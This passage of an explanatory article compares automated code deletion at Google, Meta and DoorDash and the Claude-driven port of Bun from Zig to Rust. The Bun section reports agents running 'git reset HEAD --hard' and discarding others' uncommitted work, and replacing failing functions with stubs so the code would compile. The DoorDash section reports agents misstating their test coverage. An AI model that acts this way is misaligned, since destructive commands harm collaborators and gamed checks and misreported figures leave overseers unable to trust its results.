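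3. `main2` and `lib2` have no mark, so Sensenmann proposes deleting both in one change. Deleting only `lib2` would leave `main2` unable to compile.

Tests need separate treatment. Google's testing system keeps running `lib2_test` even though no real program uses `lib2`. If Sensenmann counted those runs as use, it could delete only code that had no tests. If it ignored them, it would never mark `lib1_test` as in use, because no program depends on a test, and it would propose deleting the test of a library that people rely on.

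Google solves this by adding an arrow from each library back to its test. The mark on `lib1` then spreads to `lib1_test`, while `lib2` and `lib2_test` stay unmarked. The extra arrows create loops in the graph, so Sensenmann uses Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in which every item leads to every other. Sensenmann then keeps or deletes each group as a whole.

Pairing tests with libraries is harder when the names don't match. Norman describes one test that compresses data with one library and decompresses it with another, to check that nothing is lost. Another test checks a web server and uses a library for encoding web addresses only as a helper. Both cases look the same in the graph, but the first test belongs with both libraries and the second belongs only with the web server. Sensenmann usually pairs a test with the library whose name is most similar to the test's.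 If it paired the compression test with the compressor alone, and the company later stopped creating compressed files but still read old ones, Sensenmann would delete the compressor and the test together, leaving the decompressor without its test.

The logs also have to go back far enough. Three months of logs would have only a 25% chance of including a script that runs once a year, so the web shop would need at least a year of logs to detect the accounts department's voucher script. The shop would also have to log programs outside its own repository. This is less of a problem for Google because most of its code is in one repository, but some programs run in places that send no logs. Engineers can put such programs on a *blocklist*, which stops Sensenmann from proposing their deletion. The list also protects code that exists only as an example for other programmers.

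Sensenmann would probably have handled the wholesale portal better than the agent in the earlier example did. The shop's live refund code still needed `can_refund`, so Sensenmann would have kept the library containing it.

A person still reviews each deletion Sensenmann proposes, and each proposal includes a short explanation and links to further documentation. According to Norman, engineers' feedback is more often negative than positive, although they accept more of the deletions as the system improves. He doesn't say how often the deletions are wrong, so how much Sensenmann deletes is better evidence of its usefulness than of its accuracy.

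### Meta's code deletion system

Meta's SCARF removes dead code at the level of individual functions and variables, so it can delete one unused function from a file and leave the rest. Meta says SCARF takes a dependency graph from each programming language's compilers and adds records of activity in Meta's live systems.

The records are necessary because a program can choose which code to run while it is running. In Meta's example, an entry in a routing table sends requests for the web address `/photos/` to `PhotosController`. The code alone doesn't show whether visitors still request that address. If the logs show no requests, SCARF can remove the entry, and the controller may then be unused too.

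SCARF can also edit code that remains in use. In another of Meta's examples, a program checks whether an object is a `PhotoRenderer` and runs a separate branch if it is. If nothing in the codebase creates a `PhotoRenderer`, the program can never reach that branch, so SCARF removes both the check and the branch. SCARF bases this edit on a rule about the language rather than using a model to infer what the programmer intended.

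Early versions of SCARF checked each function or variable separately to see whether anything else used it. This missed code that was used only by other dead code, such as two abandoned functions that call each other. Analysing the whole dependency graph increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

Before deleting code, SCARF also searches the text of the codebase for the code's name, as it does before deleting data. Some programs build a call from text, and a compiler's graph may not record that call. The search makes SCARF keep some dead code, for instance when the name appears only in an unrelated file. Meta accepts this because deleting code that is still needed is a more serious error than keeping dead code.

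Over five years, SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 changes. The average change was about 270 lines, which is short enough for an engineer to read. When a reviewer catches a wrong deletion, the SCARF team looks for the kind of use that the analysis missed and adds it to the graph, which can prevent similar mistakes across the company.

Meta acknowledges that some wrong deletions have got past reviewers and reached production, where other safeguards have to catch them, but it doesn't publish how many. At this scale, even a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand would have meant about 370 wrong changes.

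Meta's descriptions differ on how much people are involved. According to the abstract of the 2023 conference paper *Dead Code Removal at Meta*, SCARF works "fully automatically, including committing code", and asks developers for input where it cannot act alone. According to the company's blog, engineers review SCARF's change requests, and it merges changes without human involvement only in some languages, where Meta has high confidence in the analysis. These accounts are compatible, but neither states how many of the 370,000 changes nobody reviewed.

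The abstract and the blog also disagree on the speed of deletion. The abstract reports 104 million deleted lines in "the last year alone", whereas the blog reports more than 100 million over five years. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) dates only the data removal to the last year, so the abstract probably applied that period to the code deletion by mistake.

### Why DoorDash used a language model

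A *feature flag* is a setting that turns part of a running program on or off. The delivery company DoorDash uses flags to release features gradually, compare two versions, or switch off a faulty feature. Once every customer has the new feature, the flag is no longer needed, but the old code and the check that chooses between old and new stay in the program.

*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how DoorDash removes stale feature flags. The company had over 56,000 flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026, and was adding about 2,300 flags a month. It estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to clean up one flag. Leaving old code in place can also be risky, and the paper cites a $460 million trading accident that began when a firm reused an old flag during a deployment.

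Uber had already built a rule-based tool for this job, Piranha, which generated cleanup changes for 1,381 stale flags. It finds places where the code checks a flag by matching patterns in the program's syntax. At DoorDash, the flag's name, the request for its value and the decision based on it are usually in three different files. This made-up example shows the arrangement:

```python
# keys.py
NEW_CHECKOUT = "enable_new_checkout"

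# flags.py
def use_new_checkout(user):
    return client.get_boolean(NEW_CHECKOUT, user, default=False)

# orders.py
if flags.use_new_checkout(user):
    new_checkout(order)
else:
    old_checkout(order)
```

A rule that searches for direct requests for `enable_new_checkout` finds nothing in `orders.py`, even though the old code must be deleted from that file. Chandratre and Datar conclude that Piranha can't work in DoorDash's code. They support this with an analysis of the code's structure, but their results don't include a trial of Piranha on the same flags.

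A tool that reads only the code also can't tell which branch to delete. The default in the example is `False`, but DoorDash might have turned the flag on for everyone. A tool that trusted the default would delete the checkout that all customers use and keep the one nobody uses. DoorDash's system therefore looks up each flag's current value on the server that controls it, then works as follows:

1. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes a final value for the flag and lists the files that need to change.
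2. An engineer confirms the value before anything is edited.
3. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, removes the flag and the code it made unnecessary. Each such agent has its own *worktree*, a separate working copy of the same Git repository.
4. The agent has an hour to get the build, the tests and an automatic style check to pass. Tests must also run at least 95% of the changed lines.
5. The agent opens a pull request and assigns it to the flag's owner. DoorDash's servers run the checks again.

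The second step is for cases that the records can't settle. *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) gives the example of an experiment that reached 60% of users before the team abandoned it. An engineer has to decide whether to finish the rollout or reverse it, because the flag's value alone doesn't show which branch the company wants.

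Separate worktrees became necessary after several agents edited the same files in early trials and produced corrupted diffs. They also make a bad cleanup easy to discard, since the team can delete its worktree.

DoorDash's definition of a stale flag is weaker evidence than Google's run logs. A flag counts as stale if the code still refers to it, nobody has changed its setting for 90 days, and it is neither retired nor on an exclusion list. An essential emergency switch could easily go unchanged for 90 days. The exclusion list and the engineer's check presumably protect such switches, but only if somebody recognises them.

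The 95% rule also protects less against wrong deletions than it seems to. It applies only to changed lines that remain after the edit, because tests can't run deleted lines. In the refund example, the agent removed two lines and added none, so the rule would have had nothing to measure in that function.

### What 50 cleanups can prove

Chandratre and Datar evaluated the 50 most recent flags that the system had processed by 14 April 2026. They sorted the cleanups by difficulty afterwards, using criteria such as how many files had to change.

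| Difficulty | Flags | Accepted at once | Accepted after a revision | Needed an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 |

On average, a cleanup took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees, not counting the engineers' time. In the five cases that needed an engineer, the agent had removed most of the dead code but missed one or two functions in a long chain. This failure is relatively harmless because it leaves extra code in the program and removes nothing customers need.

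Six pull requests failed DoorDash's automatic checks at first because tests covered too few of the changed lines. The agents had instructions to cover at least 95% of those lines but sometimes miscalculated their coverage. The servers running the checks detected the errors by measuring coverage again instead of using the agents' figures.

Chandratre and Datar found no bugs or regressions in any of the 50 changes and conclude that the system's limit is "completeness, not correctness". Their breakdown of the 14 revisions makes this less clear. In one passage, they attribute six to low test coverage and eight to leftover dead code, but in another, they attribute six to low coverage, two to leftover variables and six to incorrect changes to tests. A wrongly changed test could let a later mistake through, so it is a correctness problem even if customers never notice it.

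Finding no regressions in 50 changes also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each change had an independent chance p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

A common statistical shortcut, the *rule of three*, divides three by the number of trials, which gives 6% here. A rate of 5.8% across all 1,659 stale flags would mean about 96 regressions. The true number may be much lower, but the evaluation can't show whether it is.

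The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every regression. Chandratre and Datar don't state how long they watched the merged changes, and a fault in a rarely used feature can take months to appear. They also built the system they were judging and tested it only on Kotlin code at one company. Still, they publish more than Google, Duolingo, Atlassian and others, which they point out have described similar uses of language models without reporting success rates or analysing failures.

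### Replacing half a million lines of Bun

Porting code to another language is a different problem, because the old code is all still in use. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes and leaks.

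*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days. This cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. People were using the Zig code every day, so run logs couldn't have justified removing it. It could be removed only if the Rust version did the same job.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, a kind of safeguard the refund example lacked. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it didn't depend on the Zig code and could run unchanged against the Rust version. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and that he checked that they were running.

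At least two other Claude instances reviewed each piece of translated code without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and were told to find reasons the code was wrong. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were catching real differences, and compared much of the Zig and Rust code himself. He didn't claim to have read all of the million added lines.

The agents also interfered with each other's work. About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside, and another ran the command that restores them. Then one ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. Sumner banned these commands in the agents' instructions and divided the agents among four worktrees. Giving each agent its own worktree, as DoorDash does, would have filled the disk.

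Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced some failing functions with stubs. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He says the problem stopped a few hours later. The unchanged tests gave some protection here too.

The full suite passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026. The port still introduced 19 regressions that the team knows of, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an `assert`, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the contents of that statement in every version of the program. The agents translated it into a similar Rust statement, which the compiler leaves out of release versions:

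```rust
debug_assert!(add_to_list(file));
```

The line looks much like the original and works during testing, but in the released program the file never reaches the list. A diff wouldn't show the loss, because the line is still in the source code. Another regression came from a placeholder value that an agent never replaced. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

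More than a million comparisons therefore missed at least 19 faults, which is a small number for a translation of this size. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, although some of those fixes come from work after the merge. He works for the company that makes the model, and the count of regressions is his own.

### What happened to the old Zig code

The merge itself added 1,009,257 lines and removed only 4,024, according to Machine Herald's *Bun's Zig-to-Rust Rewrite Lands on Main in a Single Million-Line PR* (2026). A language model wrote that article, but its numbers come from GitHub, and Techzine's *Bun takes a surprising step from Zig to Rust* also mentions only a few thousand removed lines. For a time, the repository contained both the Zig and Rust versions.

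Minutes after the merge, Sumner opened a second pull request that would have removed 639,678 lines from 1,236 files, but he closed it without merging it. gu-log's *Bun Moving to Rust Should Not Have Become a Language War* (2026), a blog post from 16 May, reports that he then removed the remaining 1,290 Zig files in another pull request. However, Machine Herald reported two days later that both the Zig and Rust versions were still in the repository. gu-log's account is more convincing because it identifies the specific change, which Machine Herald may have missed.

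The old code is still available in Git's history and in *Buz*, an experimental project that continues from the last version of Bun before Rust.

Merging the new code before deleting the old resembles the two-step removal suggested earlier for the wholesale portal. A programmer can then delete the Zig files in a separate copy, rebuild Bun and run the tests to see whether the build still needs them. The pull request gu-log describes was less tidy because it also renamed functions and changed how Bun generates some of its code.

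The team also released the Rust version in stages, offering it to volunteers as a test release. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy. Bun's newest stable release was still the last Zig version at that point, so users who hit a regression could go back to it.

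### Evidence, approval and recovery

| System | Evidence that the old code could go | Who approves the change | What happens when something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensenmann | Build records and run logs | A reviewer | The reviewer rejects the deletion, or Google rolls it back |
| SCARF | Compiler data, usage logs and a text search | An engineer, or nobody in some languages | Meta corrects the analysis; other safeguards handle errors in production |
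| DoorDash | The flag's live value and an agent's search of the code | An engineer before the edit, then a reviewer | The agent revises the change, an engineer finishes it, or the team discards the worktree |
| Bun | The old tests, passing on the new code | Sumner, after reviews by Claude | The team repairs the Rust version; users can return to the last Zig release |

The two rule-based systems produce the same result from the same records. If SCARF misses one kind of use, engineers can add it to the analysis once and expect every later deletion to account for it. An agent may handle the same flag differently on a second attempt, as Chandratre and Datar acknowledge. Correcting the agent's instructions helps, but each new change still needs its own check.

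DoorDash limits this uncertainty by leaving only part of the decision to the agent. The flag server supplies the flag's value, an engineer confirms it, and the agent works out which edits follow. The engineer therefore has to answer a short question about what the feature should do, which is much easier than finding one wrongly deleted line among thousands.

Chandratre and Datar plan to skip the engineer's first check for simple on-off flags that are on for everyone and already default to on in the code. That seems a sensible place to start, because the live value and the code default would both have to be wrong before the agent deleted the wrong branch. An engineer confirmed the value in all 50 evaluated cleanups, so those results can't be used to estimate how often skipping the check would cause an error. DoorDash could measure this by having the system record its decision before the engineer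 answers and counting how often the two disagree.
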